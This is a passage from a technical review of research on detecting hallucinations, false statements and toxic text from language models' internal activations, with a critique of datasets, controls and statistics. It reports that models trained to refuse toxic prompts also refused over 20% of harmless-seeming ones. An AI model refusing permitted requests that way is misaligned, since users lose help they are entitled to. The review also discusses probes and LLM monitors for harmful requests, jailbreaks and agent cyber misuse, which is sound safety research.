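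The differences among the hallucination datasets are much larger than that. Their results range from 0.9 to 3.1, with toxicity, untrue statements and harmful requests all in between. The model and the family of detectors are the same throughout, so these results can't support a general claim that hallucination is harder to detect than toxicity. Hallucination was easier to detect than toxicity on HaluEval's questions and much harder on FAVA.

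Detecting hallucinations in FAVA is a very different task from detecting them in HaluEval. A FAVA passage counts as positive if it contains even one error, such as a wrong name, a wrong relation between two things, an invented entity, a subjective claim or an unverifiable statement. The detector therefore has to catch a single wrong date in a long, otherwise correct passage using only the last token's activations. On HaluEval's questions it classifies a single answer, and its 93.8% score may largely reflect the recognisable style of ChatGPT's false answers.

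Another reason for the lower score on HaluEval's general subset is that the detector's directions come from the question-answering data. The test is only partly one of transfer, though, because the second stage learns from labelled validation examples in the general subset. A logistic probe on the best single layer had an F1 of 0.244 there, and combining layers raised it to 0.638. Some of that improvement probably comes from those labelled examples rather than the extra layers.

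A seventh dataset, HaluEval-Wild, doesn't belong in the table because the detectors were given user queries that are likely to provoke hallucinations, rather than hallucinations themselves. The task is to sort the queries into six types, such as those that need complex reasoning or contain mistakes. The best detector sorted 70% of them correctly.

### How much the method matters

The nonlinear part of the method added little on the easier datasets. On HaluEval's questions, logistic regression in both stages reached 93.5%, compared with 93.8% for RFMs. Combining layers mattered more for toxicity. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best single layer had an F1 of 0.648 and the best combination had 0.729. With the larger Llama-3.3-70B, plain linear regression in both stages gave the best result on ToxicChat, 0.754, though ToxicChat-T5-Large, a classifier built for that dataset, scored 0.772.

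On FAVA, RFMs had an F1 of 0.652, linear regression 0.620 and logistic regression 0.355. Since linear regression came close to RFMs, nonlinearity can't explain most of the gap between RFMs and logistic regression. More likely, the logistic detector's cut-off was too high and it flagged too few passages, which lowers F1 even when the underlying scores are reasonable. The results are also noisy, because each test used only 100 passages and accuracy varied by about 4 points between splits. GPT-4o, with no training on FAVA, had a slightly higher F1 (0.660) than the best detector and an accuracy of 66.9%.

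GPT-4o also judged the other datasets by answering a direct question about each text. It was well behind on HaluEval's questions (65% accuracy) and ToxicChat (an F1 of 0.544), and about level on TruthGen (0.899), where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated many of the statements. On AgentHarm its F1 was 0.127, meaning it labelled only about 7% of the harmful requests as harmful. Such a low score suggests that GPT-4o interpreted "would be harmful for an LLM agent to execute" differently from the way the dataset's labels define harm.

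A few of the judge scores look like misprints. GPT-4o has exactly the same accuracy, F1 and error margins on both parts of HaluEval. When Gemma judged TruthGen directly, its reported accuracy was 51.9% and its F1 was 0.887, but F1 can be at most 0.68 at that accuracy. These entries don't affect the detectors' scores.

Beaglehole and colleagues conclude from the gap between detectors and judges that "the models know more than they express in responses", as the team writes in *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements*, UC San Diego's press release on the *Science* paper. That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. The judges got one question and no examples, whereas the detectors on HaluEval learned from thousands of labelled examples from the same dataset, including any quirks it has. The gap was small on TruthGen, where asking Llama-3.1-8B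 directly gave an F1 of 0.845, against 0.890 for its best detector.

### Harassment, violence and wrong answers in ChatGPT-4o

In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) ran one set of probes on activations from a version of ChatGPT-4o. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. They found that asking the model directly was a reasonable baseline, and that probes could do substantially better with enough training data. When extra computation was acceptable, the best approach was to combine the two by putting a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text and training the probe on the activations that follow. The probe can then use the model's own answer.

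Even with one model and one recipe, the tasks differ in ways that would affect any ranking:

| Task | Positive / negative test examples | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 149 / 373 | Experts |
| Violence | 222 / 300 | Experts |
| Wrong answers | 1,013 / 1,017 | A language model with an answer key |
| Sentiment | 871 / 835 | The review dataset |

The hallucination task also leaves out the uncertain cases. Tillman and Mossing had ChatGPT-4o answer each question from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, five times. They kept a question only if all five answers were right or all five were wrong. This filtering gives cleaner labels, and the training and test sets share no questions. But it also gives every answer to a question the same label, so a probe could do well by recognising the kind of question that ChatGPT-4o always gets wrong, without detecting anything about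 the particular answer. Questions that the model gets right three times out of five would be a harder test, and they would come up when a detector is in use.

### A comparison that includes mathematics

No published study seems to have run one probe on factual errors, toxic text and mathematical text with comparable labels. The closest is *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about controlling what models write but also tests how well RFM directions detect 11 concepts. The classes were balanced, and most tasks had 200 training prompts and 100 test prompts, which avoids several of the problems above.

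With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy at the best layer was 100% on GSM8K (school maths problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions), and 90% on ToxicChat. ToxicChat had the lowest accuracy of the 11 tasks in all four models that Hsu and colleagues tested. The dataset names alone are not enough to conclude that mathematics and truth are easy to detect and toxicity is hard.

In the first two tasks, however, the labels depend on an instruction in the prompt. Both classes of the GSM8K task consist of maths problems, and the positive ones add a request for step-by-step reasoning, so the probe doesn't have to tell mathematics from other text. In the MMLU task, the positive prompts ask for a correct answer and the negative ones ask for an incorrect answer. The probe is applied before the model has answered, so there is no hallucination to detect. In ToxicChat, by contrast, the two classes are different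 messages, and no fixed phrase separates them.

Fixed phrases are very easy to detect. As a control, Hsu and colleagues projected Llama-3.1-8B's activations onto a random direction at each layer and trained the classifier on that single number. At the best layer, the classifier still averaged 90% accuracy over the 11 tasks. A template's wording apparently changes the activations in so many directions that a random one often captures the change, so high accuracy on such a task is not evidence that the model has a special direction for the concept.

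### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Every task should use the same model and the same rule for choosing a layer. In Hsu and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B, the score on ToxicChat was 10 points below the score on GSM8K at the best layer, but 17.5 points below when they averaged over all layers. Using one fixed layer for every task could favour tasks whose scores peak at that layer. It is fairer to choose the layer separately for each task, using validation data and the same number of candidate layers each time.

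Each task should have the same number of training examples, and ideally the comparison should be repeated with several training set sizes. A task with a strong signal may need only 50 examples, while detection on another may keep improving up to 10,000, so the ranking of the tasks could change with the amount of data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tests probes separately under scarce data, unequal classes, wrong labels and a change in the type of text, but the tasks in a comparison often differ in all four ways at once.

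Class balance is the easiest of these to fix. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), a study of invented references, discards examples from the larger class in both the training and test data until the two classes are the same size.

Label quality is harder to equalise, and a simple calculation shows how much it can matter. Suppose the classes are equal in size and a share ε of the test labels is wrong at random. The measured AUROC is then

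0.5 + (1 − 2ε)(A − 0.5),

where A is the AUROC with correct labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector scores 0.90, and one that deserves 0.97 scores about 0.88. A task can therefore look harder than another only because its labels are worse. Errors that follow a pattern can have the opposite effect, since a probe may learn the pattern and get credit for it.

The source of the text may be the most important factor. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning tasks with 100% accuracy at one layer, but only because the tasks differed in format. The model didn't reason differently in the three cases. The result was highly significant when compared with 5,000 random shufflings of the labels, but this test could not have revealed the problem, because shuffling breaks the labels' link with the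 format as well as with the reasoning.

For hallucination, researchers can hold much of the text fixed by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. They can't do the same for mathematical content, because an equation and a sentence about gardening have to differ in their words and symbols. Toxicity falls in between, since changing a word or two can sometimes make an insult harmless. Differences in probe scores between the three tasks will therefore partly reflect how much the wording differs within each task, even in a carefully designed experiment. The best available remedy is to run the text-only control on each dataset and compare how much the activations add to its score.

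## Controlled tests on written true and false answers

Written-answer tests, in which researchers supply both the true and the false answers, grew out of experiments on single statements.

### From true statements to a truth direction

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, guessed that keeping track of whether the last statement was true would help a model predict what comes next. For example, a text that states "The sun orbits the Earth" is fairly likely to go on to call this an old misconception, whereas one that states "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to other planets. If the model does keep track, a classifier should be able to find the information in its activations.

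The researchers collected 6,084 sentences on six topics. For five of the topics, they took facts from tables, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false sentences by swapping in a value from another row, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained a small neural network on the language model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about the test topic. At the best layer, average accuracy was 83% for Llama 2-7B and 71% for OPT-6.7B. For Llama, accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities, perhaps because the model's training data contained more about cities.

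As a control, they trained the same network on sentence embeddings from BERT, an older and smaller language model, and got 54%, which is close to chance. BERT has some factual knowledge, so the control tested more than wording. This makes the low score more convincing, because even wording plus a little knowledge was not enough to separate true statements from false ones.

However, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on statements containing "not", according to *Truth is universal*. A probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" might learn only that the two names go together, and would then also give "Paris is not in France" a high truth score.

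In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built datasets to separate truth from this kind of association. One contains sentences such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" (true) and "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false). They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country occurs in the true sentences, so a sentence that ends in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. A second dataset negates the same sentences. In the first dataset, the correlation between truth and the log probability that Llama 2-70B assigns to a sentence is 0.85. In the negated dataset it is −0.63, because the most probable country often makes the sentence false, as "France" does after "The city of Paris is not in".

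A probe trained to tell probable from improbable endings of texts that state no facts did worse than chance at detecting truth on datasets where true sentences tend to be improbable. Detecting truth therefore requires measuring more than how probable the text is.

In the two larger Llama 2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, true and false sentences separated visibly along the two directions in which the activations varied most. This is unusual, and it happened because sentences within a dataset differ in little else. The directions for different datasets did not always agree. In the 13-billion model, true and false sentences separated in opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", but in the 70-billion model they separated in the same direction. The directions for the city sentences and their negations also changed across the layers of the 13-billion model,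 from opposite to perpendicular to aligned. Marks and Tegmark interpret the early direction as something like "these two names are closely associated" and the later one as closer to truth.

Marks and Tegmark's most persuasive result is that, in the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons reached over 95% accuracy on sentences about what Spanish words mean. It's hard to think of a surface cue that "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" shares with a wrong translation of "nariz". The probes could still be detecting something close to truth, such as whether a statement is commonly believed, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish the two with their simple, uncontroversial sentences.

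Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed how such a direction could arise. They trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts. Much later it learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly, which improved its predictions of later tokens, much as Azaria and Mitchell had guessed.

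### How much of the signal is a difference of means

Lee and colleagues tested longer benchmark answers instead of short statements. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 4,135 answers from TruthfulQA, 20,000 from the dialogue part of HaluEval, and 5,848 from FaithDial, a collection of information-seeking conversations. They gave each model every answer with its context and saved the last token's activation. They then trained probes on four fifths of the data and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been the test set.

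The table gives average AUROCs over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression without the penalty | 0.928 |
| Shrinkage discriminant analysis | 0.920 |
| Difference of means plus four other directions | 0.891 |
| Difference of means alone | 0.834 |
| Penalised logistic regression on whitened activations | 0.790 |
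| Linear probe after removing the difference of means | 0.499 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the difference of means, which they call the "mean shift", accounts for most of the signal. That single direction gives 78% of the unpenalised probe's advantage over chance.

This score fits the reported discriminability fairly well. Lee and colleagues report a Cohen's d, the same quantity as d', of 1.2 to 1.6 along the direction. If scores are normally distributed, that implies an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.87, the same range they measured. The implied and measured values agree to within 0.02 on HaluEval and FaithDial, but not on TruthfulQA, where a d' of about 1.6 to 1.7 implies an AUROC of 0.87 or 0.88 and the measured value is only about 0.82. If Lee and colleagues computed d' on the same answers that defined the direction, that would inflate it, probably most on TruthfulQA, the smallest of the three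 datasets.

The drop to 0.499 looks like the most striking result in the table, but it is a mathematical certainty, apart from sampling error. Let v be the difference of means and u the vector of length 1 in the same direction. Removing the direction replaces each activation a with

a − (a · u)u.

The difference between the class means then becomes v − (v · u)u, which is zero because v lies along u. *LEACE* (2023), a study of how to erase concepts from activations, proves that when the class means are equal, a linear probe can do no better than give every example the same output. The loss that a probe minimises in training is convex, so its average over a class can't be lower than its value at the class mean. If both classes have the same mean, giving every example the probe's output at that mean therefore does at least as well as the probe itself.

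The same drop would therefore occur with labels for toxicity, language or any other property of the text. The drop also doesn't show that the removed direction contained most of the signal. In the earlier example with one quiet and one noisy dimension, the difference of means is (1, 3). This direction gives an AUROC of only 0.65, while the best linear direction gives 0.93. After removing (1, 3), the only direction left is (3, −1), along which the means differ by 3 × 1 − 1 × 3 = 0. The best AUROC falls from 0.93 to 0.5, even though the removed direction was a poor detector. Lee and colleagues also centred each class on its own mean and got 0.503, for the same reason.

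The evidence for a dominant mean shift is therefore the 0.834, and what matters is how to explain the gap between that and 0.952. Discriminant analysis would correct the difference of means for noise, but its covariance matrix is hard to estimate accurately in so many dimensions. Shrinkage replaces the estimate S with a compromise,

(1 − λ)S + λsI,

where s is the average variance, I is the identity matrix, and λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 every direction counts as equally noisy, and the result is the plain difference of means. At λ = 0 it is ordinary discriminant analysis.

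Shrinkage analysis reached 0.920, which closes about 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952. This method uses only the two means and a shared covariance, so that part of the gap comes from allowing for noise, without using any further difference between true and false answers. Lee and colleagues suggest that the rest may reflect scores that aren't normally distributed, or the way the penalty in logistic regression suppresses unhelpful dimensions.

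Marks and Tegmark had argued that the best classifier may not give the best estimate of a model's "truth direction". Suppose the model represents truth along one line and an irrelevant feature along another that isn't perpendicular to it. A probe can classify better by tilting away from the irrelevant feature, but it then points less accurately along the truth line.

Whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, hurt the probe because it magnified thousands of directions that contained almost nothing but noise. More elaborate detectors didn't help either. A neural network with 256 hidden units scored within 0.002 of logistic regression in every combination, and none of twelve other designs beat logistic regression, so a straight boundary seems to be enough for this kind of test.

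### Strong signals in the first layer

A simple probe could also score highly if true and false answers differed in style. Some of the clearest signs of this come from *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026). The paper compares probes with other detectors in chat versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen that were quantised, meaning their weights were stored with fewer bits (four each) so that the models fit on a cheap graphics card. The ranges cover the three models.

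| Dataset | Linear probe, best layer | Attention entropy, best of three blocks | Sampling methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.915 | 0.489–0.603 | 0.433–0.541 |
| HaluEval questions | 0.997–0.998 | 0.866–0.941 | 0.439–0.529 |
| FEVER | 0.921–0.960 | 0.580–0.686 | 0.425–0.527 |
| Synthetic facts | 0.998–1.000 | 0.639–0.774 | 0.489–0.528 |

FEVER consists of claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes. The probe scores are less precise than they look because each test set has only 80 of the dataset's 400 items. An AUROC of 0.91 on 40 true and 40 false answers has a 95% interval of roughly 0.85 to 0.98. The perfect scores on synthetic facts are even less informative. Aiersilan built that dataset from 78 facts, with one true and one false statement for each. That gives only 156 statements, so unless Aiersilan varied the wording, many of the 400 items are repeats, and a random split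 will put copies of the same statement in both the training and test sets.

Attention entropy measures how widely the last token of the answer spreads its attention over the text. If aⱼ is the share of attention that goes to token j, the entropy is

H = −Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ.

Attention entropy is 0 if all the attention goes to one token and about 4.6 if it is spread evenly over 100 tokens. On HaluEval, the entropy in the model's first block already separated true from false answers with an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.94.

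The first block receives only token embeddings and positions, so the entropy can depend only on which tokens the text contains, where they are, and how many there are. The model has not yet retrieved facts about the subject or worked out what the sentence claims. A detector that performs this well with so little information suggests that true and false answers differ in superficial ways. They may differ in length, for example, which could affect the entropy because attention can spread over more tokens in a longer text.

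Aiersilan offers a different explanation. The HaluEval prompts include a passage of background knowledge, and when the passage supports the answer, attention concentrates on the relevant tokens. That would explain why the first-block signal was strong only on HaluEval, the one dataset with such a passage. But in the first block this can be little more than word matching, which can be a useful cue but doesn't test whether the answer is correct. If the passage mentions Delhi, the last token of the answer "Delhi" has an identical token to attend to, and so does the last token of "The office is not in Delhi".

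ChatGPT's style is another likely cue in HaluEval. For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT generate only the false samples, which they then filtered. The questions, dialogues and summaries come from existing datasets, which *aiXamine* (2025), a description of a safety-testing platform, lists as HotpotQA, OpenDialKG and CNN/Daily Mail. If the true answer is a bare name and the false one is a full sentence, a probe can score 0.997 by distinguishing the two formats.

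Hussain and Kantarcioglu, whose word-overlap score reached 0.98 on HaluEval, found the same problem to varying degrees on other datasets. The score was 0.89 on a legal dataset, 0.71 on the medical dataset MedHallu, and lowest on TruthfulQA. They argue that a method based on activations hasn't been shown to detect anything internal to the model unless it beats this score. This is slightly too strong, because the score compares an answer with the reference answer, which a probe never receives. A classifier trained only on the text of the answers would be a fairer comparison.

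The sampling methods score near chance for a simpler reason. INSIDE has the model write ten answers to a question and measures how much their final activations vary, while self-consistency has it write five and measures how well they agree. Both assume that a model's answers vary more on questions it can't reliably answer correctly. But in a written-answer test the benchmark supplies the answer, and neither method uses it. Apart from random variation, "What is the capital of France?" gets the same score whether the supplied answer is "Paris" or "Berlin". If every question appears once with a true answer and once with a false one, the two groups have the same distribution of scores, and the expected AUROC is exactly 0.5.

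Aiersilan gives essentially this explanation and doesn't take the result as evidence against sampling. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of generated text, one sampling method averages about 70 out of 100. Scores of 0.95 for probes and 0.50 for sampling on written answers therefore don't show which would work better on a model's own answers.

### How far the controls go

Lee and colleagues considered whether their mean shift reflects length or style, and their check on length is convincing. The number of words in an answer gives an AUROC of only 0.546 on TruthfulQA, 0.610 on HaluEval's dialogues and 0.511 on FaithDial, and correcting for length changes the probe's score by at most 0.003. *Grounding Probes* (2026), in which one model checks responses that other models wrote, grouped the responses into ten bands by length and compared only those within the same band. The AUROC fell from 0.894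 to 0.881, so length explained little there too. Neither check covers HaluEval's questions, where Aiersilan found the strong first-block signal.

True and false answers can also differ in ways other than length. If true answers to TruthfulQA deny popular beliefs more often than false ones, words like "nothing" and "not" would be a cue even if the answers had equal lengths. False answers could also be more specific or more confident in tone.

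The other replies are weaker. When Lee and colleagues assigned labels at random, the AUROC fell to 0.500, but it would also fall for a probe that detects only style, as with the shuffled labels in the study of reasoning tasks. The mean shift appeared in all three models, but all three received the same texts, including any cues in them. The collapse after removing the direction is the mathematical result described above. The last reply is a steering experiment that Lee and colleagues call a pilot, run on one model and one dataset.

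They also split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The average similarity between directions from different datasets was 0.12. They take this as evidence that different types of hallucination have different directions. The result fits the rival explanation just as well, since the two halves of TruthfulQA share the same authors and style of false answer, whereas different datasets don't.

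Two of their other results make surface cues a more plausible explanation. First, the very small Qwen2-0.5B reached 0.865 on TruthfulQA and 0.926 on HaluEval. A model that small has limited factual knowledge, although the dialogues may supply some of the facts it needs. Scores rose with model size, up to 0.979 on TruthfulQA for Llama-3.1-70B, so knowledge probably contributes as well. Second, a probe given 100 randomly chosen dimensions of the activation, out of about 4,000, still scored 0.840. The difference between the classes is evidently spread across many dimensions, as it was for the fixed phrases that Hsu and colleagues could detect along random directions.

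The way the data are split could also inflate the TruthfulQA scores. The 4,135 answers belong to only 817 questions, about five each, and true answers to the same question often resemble each other. Lee and colleagues describe splits that balance the classes, but this doesn't prevent answers to the same question from appearing in both the training and test sets. A probe may therefore score well partly because test answers resemble those it was trained on.

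A text-only control would settle much of this, but Lee and colleagues don't report one. They concede that only tests on freely generated text could rule out such confounds, and they describe their conclusions as "paradigm-bounded statements about the controlled measurement setting". That limit is sensible, since their direction failed on Qwen's own answers.

Even with perfect controls, a written-answer test would measure how a model represents text that someone else wrote. That is directly relevant when one model checks another's output, as in *Grounding Probes*. It is less relevant to a model's own errors. A model's activations might contain a signal that "Berlin" is wrong when a benchmark supplies it, but no such signal for the errors the model makes itself. The model may make those errors because the signal is missing.

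When a model plays a character, a probe may detect what is true or what the character believes is true. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer as characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. They applied eight existing truth probes to 8,916 responses. Many of the probes failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. The researchers call for training data in which truth isn't correlated with other concepts.

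The older datasets of short statements come closer to this than HaluEval does. Azaria and Mitchell swap values between rows of a table, and Marks and Tegmark make each country appear as often in false statements as in true ones. Every wrong ending is therefore the right ending for another statement, so the false statements can't be identified by their endings or style alone. This method is harder to apply to a paragraph of explanation, because a passage moved from another answer would usually be off topic as well as false.

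## Studies of toxic text labelled by people

Replacing one country with another can make a true sentence false without changing its style. Changing whether a text is toxic usually alters its style too, because the offence often lies in the words themselves. A probe may therefore do well on toxicity just by recognising vocabulary. Whether recognising vocabulary is enough depends on how people labelled the texts.

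### How a text gets its label

Four datasets recur in this research.

| Dataset | Texts | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | Opening parts of sentences from the web | A score from Perspective API |
| Jigsaw | Comments from online discussions | The votes of several raters |
| ToxiGen | Statements about minority groups, written by GPT-3 | Whether the prompt to GPT-3 contained toxic or harmless examples, with people checking a sample |
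| ToxicChat | Real messages from users to a chatbot | Researchers, with help from automatic filtering |

RealToxicityPrompts labels come from Perspective API, a classifier trained on people's ratings, so they reflect human judgement indirectly. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also uses labels from a classifier. A language model continues toxic comments, another classifier scores the continuations, and those scoring 0.5 or more are labelled toxic. A probe trained on such labels learns to predict the classifier's output, including its mistakes.

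In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) count a RealToxicityPrompts text as toxic if it scores at least 0.5 and as harmless if it scores under 0.2, and they drop everything in between. Leaving out these doubtful cases makes the classes easier to separate than they would be in practice.

Rude words are the most obvious thing a probe could learn instead of toxicity. "This is fucking brilliant" is praise, and "People like you shouldn't be allowed to vote" is an insult with no rude words. A probe could also learn topic. If comments that mention gay people are toxic more often than other comments in the training data, the probe can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. ToxiGen guards against this by including both toxic and harmless statements about the same groups.

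In chatbot data, "toxic" often means that the user wants something harmful, even if they ask politely. For example, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts the prompt "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?" as toxic, but not "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?", which only sounds alarming. Neither prompt contains an insult, so a probe for insults should not flag either.

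Disagreement among raters also limits how well any detector can do. Suppose 60% of all possible raters would call a comment toxic. A majority of three randomly chosen raters would call it toxic 65% of the time, so the best possible detector would still get 35% of such comments wrong.

### Trained probes and text classifiers

Trained probes usually separate harmful from harmless text well. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), linear probes for different kinds of harmful content had a mean AUROC of about 0.97 and a mean accuracy of about 90%. The AUROC was at least 0.94 at every layer except layer 2. Differences in vocabulary could produce similar scores, so these results mean little without a text-only control.

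*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes with text-only classifiers on XSTest. Vocabulary is a poor guide in this dataset because it contains both unsafe prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Probes on models from four families had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier, 0.679 for single words and 0.508 for prompt length. The probe outperformed the text classifier in all eight folds for all four families. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about harmfulness beyond the choice of words, though a text classifier that took whole sentences into account would be a stricter test.

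*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared LlamaGuard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe content, with a probe, a logistic regression on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The probe caught 64.7% of harmful requests with a false alarm rate of 3.7%, and LlamaGuard caught 97.4% with a rate of 3.0%. This comparison favours LlamaGuard, which was trained to detect exactly this sort of request, while the probe was tested on datasets held out of its training. On jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, the probe led by about 31 points. Results also depend on the choice of text classifier. ProtectAI Guard v2, which specialises in detecting malicious instructions hidden in a prompt, caught none of the harmful requests.

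*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports a higher detection rate for a probe that detects hacking by AI agents. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in held-out records of agents' work, with a threshold set to flag at most 5% of the harmless records used for validation. These figures aren't directly comparable with the ones for single requests, because the detection rate is calculated over chunks and the false alarm limit over whole records.

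McKenzie and colleagues tested a stricter limit of 1% false alarms. Their best probe, on Llama-3.3-70B, caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. High-stakes conversations include requests for medical or investment advice, so these results are only indirect evidence about toxicity. But they show that a probe with an AUROC above 0.95 on development data can still miss more than half of the positives when false alarms must be rare. McKenzie and colleagues consider neither kind of monitor good enough to act alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

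They got better results when the probe checked every conversation and passed its least certain cases to a language model. *Activation Monitoring* found that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated, which is a reason this should work. If two detectors each miss 20% of harmful texts and their misses are independent, only 4% get past both. Flagging every text that either detector marks as harmful would also add up their false alarms, though, so it's more efficient to reserve the second detector for doubtful cases.

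### Toxic subspaces and single dimensions

Some researchers look for the part of the activation that is responsible for toxicity. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, searched for a small set of directions, a *subspace*, in four models including Mistral-7B:

1. The model continues 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with toxicity scores above 0.5.
2. A toxicity classifier scores each continuation, then scores it again with one token removed. If the score drops far enough, that token counts as toxic.
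3. For each toxic token y, the researchers compute the gradient of log p(y) with respect to the final-layer activation h. It points in the direction in which a small change to h would make the token more likely fastest.
4. A singular value decomposition of all the gradients finds the few directions that they share most.

Removing part of each activation's component in this subspace reduced the toxicity of Mistral-7B's output by 38%. However, a subspace that can be used to control a model's output may not be good for detecting toxicity in its input.

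The construction also favours vocabulary. If the output layer is linear, so that each token v has an output vector w_v and a predicted probability p_v, the gradient in step 3 is

∇ log p(y) = w_y − Σ_v p_v w_v.

This is the toxic token's output vector minus the average output vector the model was predicting, so the subspace is built largely from the output vectors of rude words. Singh and colleagues rightly point out that toxicity often depends on context, and they judge whole continuations, but step 2 turns those judgements back into a list of tokens.

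Fereidouni and colleagues looked at single dimensions. At layer 15 of Gemma-3 4B and Qwen3-1.7B, they computed how well each dimension separates 5,000 toxic from 5,000 harmless prompts. They kept a dimension only if its AUROC differed from 0.5 by more than seven times

σ₀ = √((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊n₋)),

which is the standard deviation of the AUROC when there is no real difference between the classes. That is a very strict test of whether a difference exists, but not of its size. With 5,000 examples per class, σ₀ is 0.0058, so any dimension with an AUROC below 0.46 or above 0.54 passes. An AUROC of 0.54 corresponds to a d' of only about 0.14.

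Weak dimensions can still add up. If they are independent and a detector weights them properly, their squared d' values add, so k equally good dimensions give

d' = 0.14 √k.

Two hundred such dimensions would together reach a d' of 2, or an AUROC of 0.92, if they didn't overlap in what they measure. Real dimensions do overlap, so more than 200 would be needed, but a trained probe can use thousands. The results for probes trained on kinds of harmful content are consistent with this. When the researchers retrained these probes on activations with some directions projected out, the mean AUROC fell only from about 0.97 to 0.96.

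### Clusters, class centres and a single axis

Three studies seem to show that toxic text does not separate. None of them trained a probe on the texts it tested.

Lu and colleagues studied why models refuse harmless requests. They trained three models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B) to refuse toxic prompts, and the models also refused more than 20% of prompts that only seemed toxic. To test whether the activations distinguish the two kinds of prompt, the researchers took 250 seemingly toxic and 300 truly toxic prompts from XSTest and ran k-means clustering at every layer. K-means places two centres among the activations, assigns each activation to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. The researchers used the labels only afterwards, to decide which cluster to call toxic. At every layer, the clusters matched the labels for less than 76% of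 prompts. Calling every prompt toxic would have been right for 55%.

Lu and colleagues conclude that it is "inherently difficult" to separate the two kinds of prompt from activations alone. K-means can't show this, because it splits the prompts along whatever difference among them is largest. For example, if the two classes lie 3 apart along one direction, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, a probe could be 93% accurate. But if the prompts also vary along an irrelevant direction, such as prompt length, with a standard deviation of 3, splitting them by length puts the cluster centres about 4.8 apart, while splitting them along the first direction puts the centres only 3.1 apart. K-means will therefore split the prompts by length, and its accuracy on toxicity will be about 50%.

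The trained probes were also tested on XSTest prompts, though in other models, and their AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 show that the classes can be separated better than the clusters suggest. But the gap is smaller than it looks, because AUROC and accuracy use different scales. For normally distributed scores, those AUROCs correspond to a best accuracy of about 79% to 85%, so XSTest is moderately difficult even for a probe trained with labels.

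*Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) measured how well activations in GPT-OSS-20B and BERT-large separate hateful tweets from others. It used 100 hateful and 100 other tweets about the 2020 US election, and averaged the final-layer activations of each tweet. It then divided the average distance between tweets of different classes by the average distance between tweets of the same class, so a ratio of 1 means no separation. With cosine distance, the ratio was 1.012 in both models. When the two classes were sentences about computer science and lines from Shakespeare, it was 1.41 in GPT-OSS and 1.49 in BERT.

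Good detection is possible even with a ratio this close to 1. Cosine distance behaves like squared distance between activations scaled to the same length. For squared distances averaged over pairs, the ratio is 1 plus the trace Fisher ratio. A ratio of 1.012 implies only that d' is at least 0.15. In the earlier example with 4,000 dimensions, the ratio would be 1.001 even though a detector could be 93% accurate. But a ratio of 1.012 could also arise if the activations did not differ between the classes. If the within-class average included each tweet's zero distance to itself, that alone would give a ratio of 1.010 with 100 tweets per class.

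Ponde and colleagues interpret the drop in the ratio from about 1.4, in the comparison with Shakespeare, to 1.01 as a move from a clear distinction to a contested one. But the Shakespeare comparison also involves two topics, while the other involves only one. BERT's results favour topic as the explanation, because its ratio for information security and the theory of computation, two neighbouring fields with similar vocabulary, was 1.51, slightly higher than its ratio for computer science and Shakespeare.

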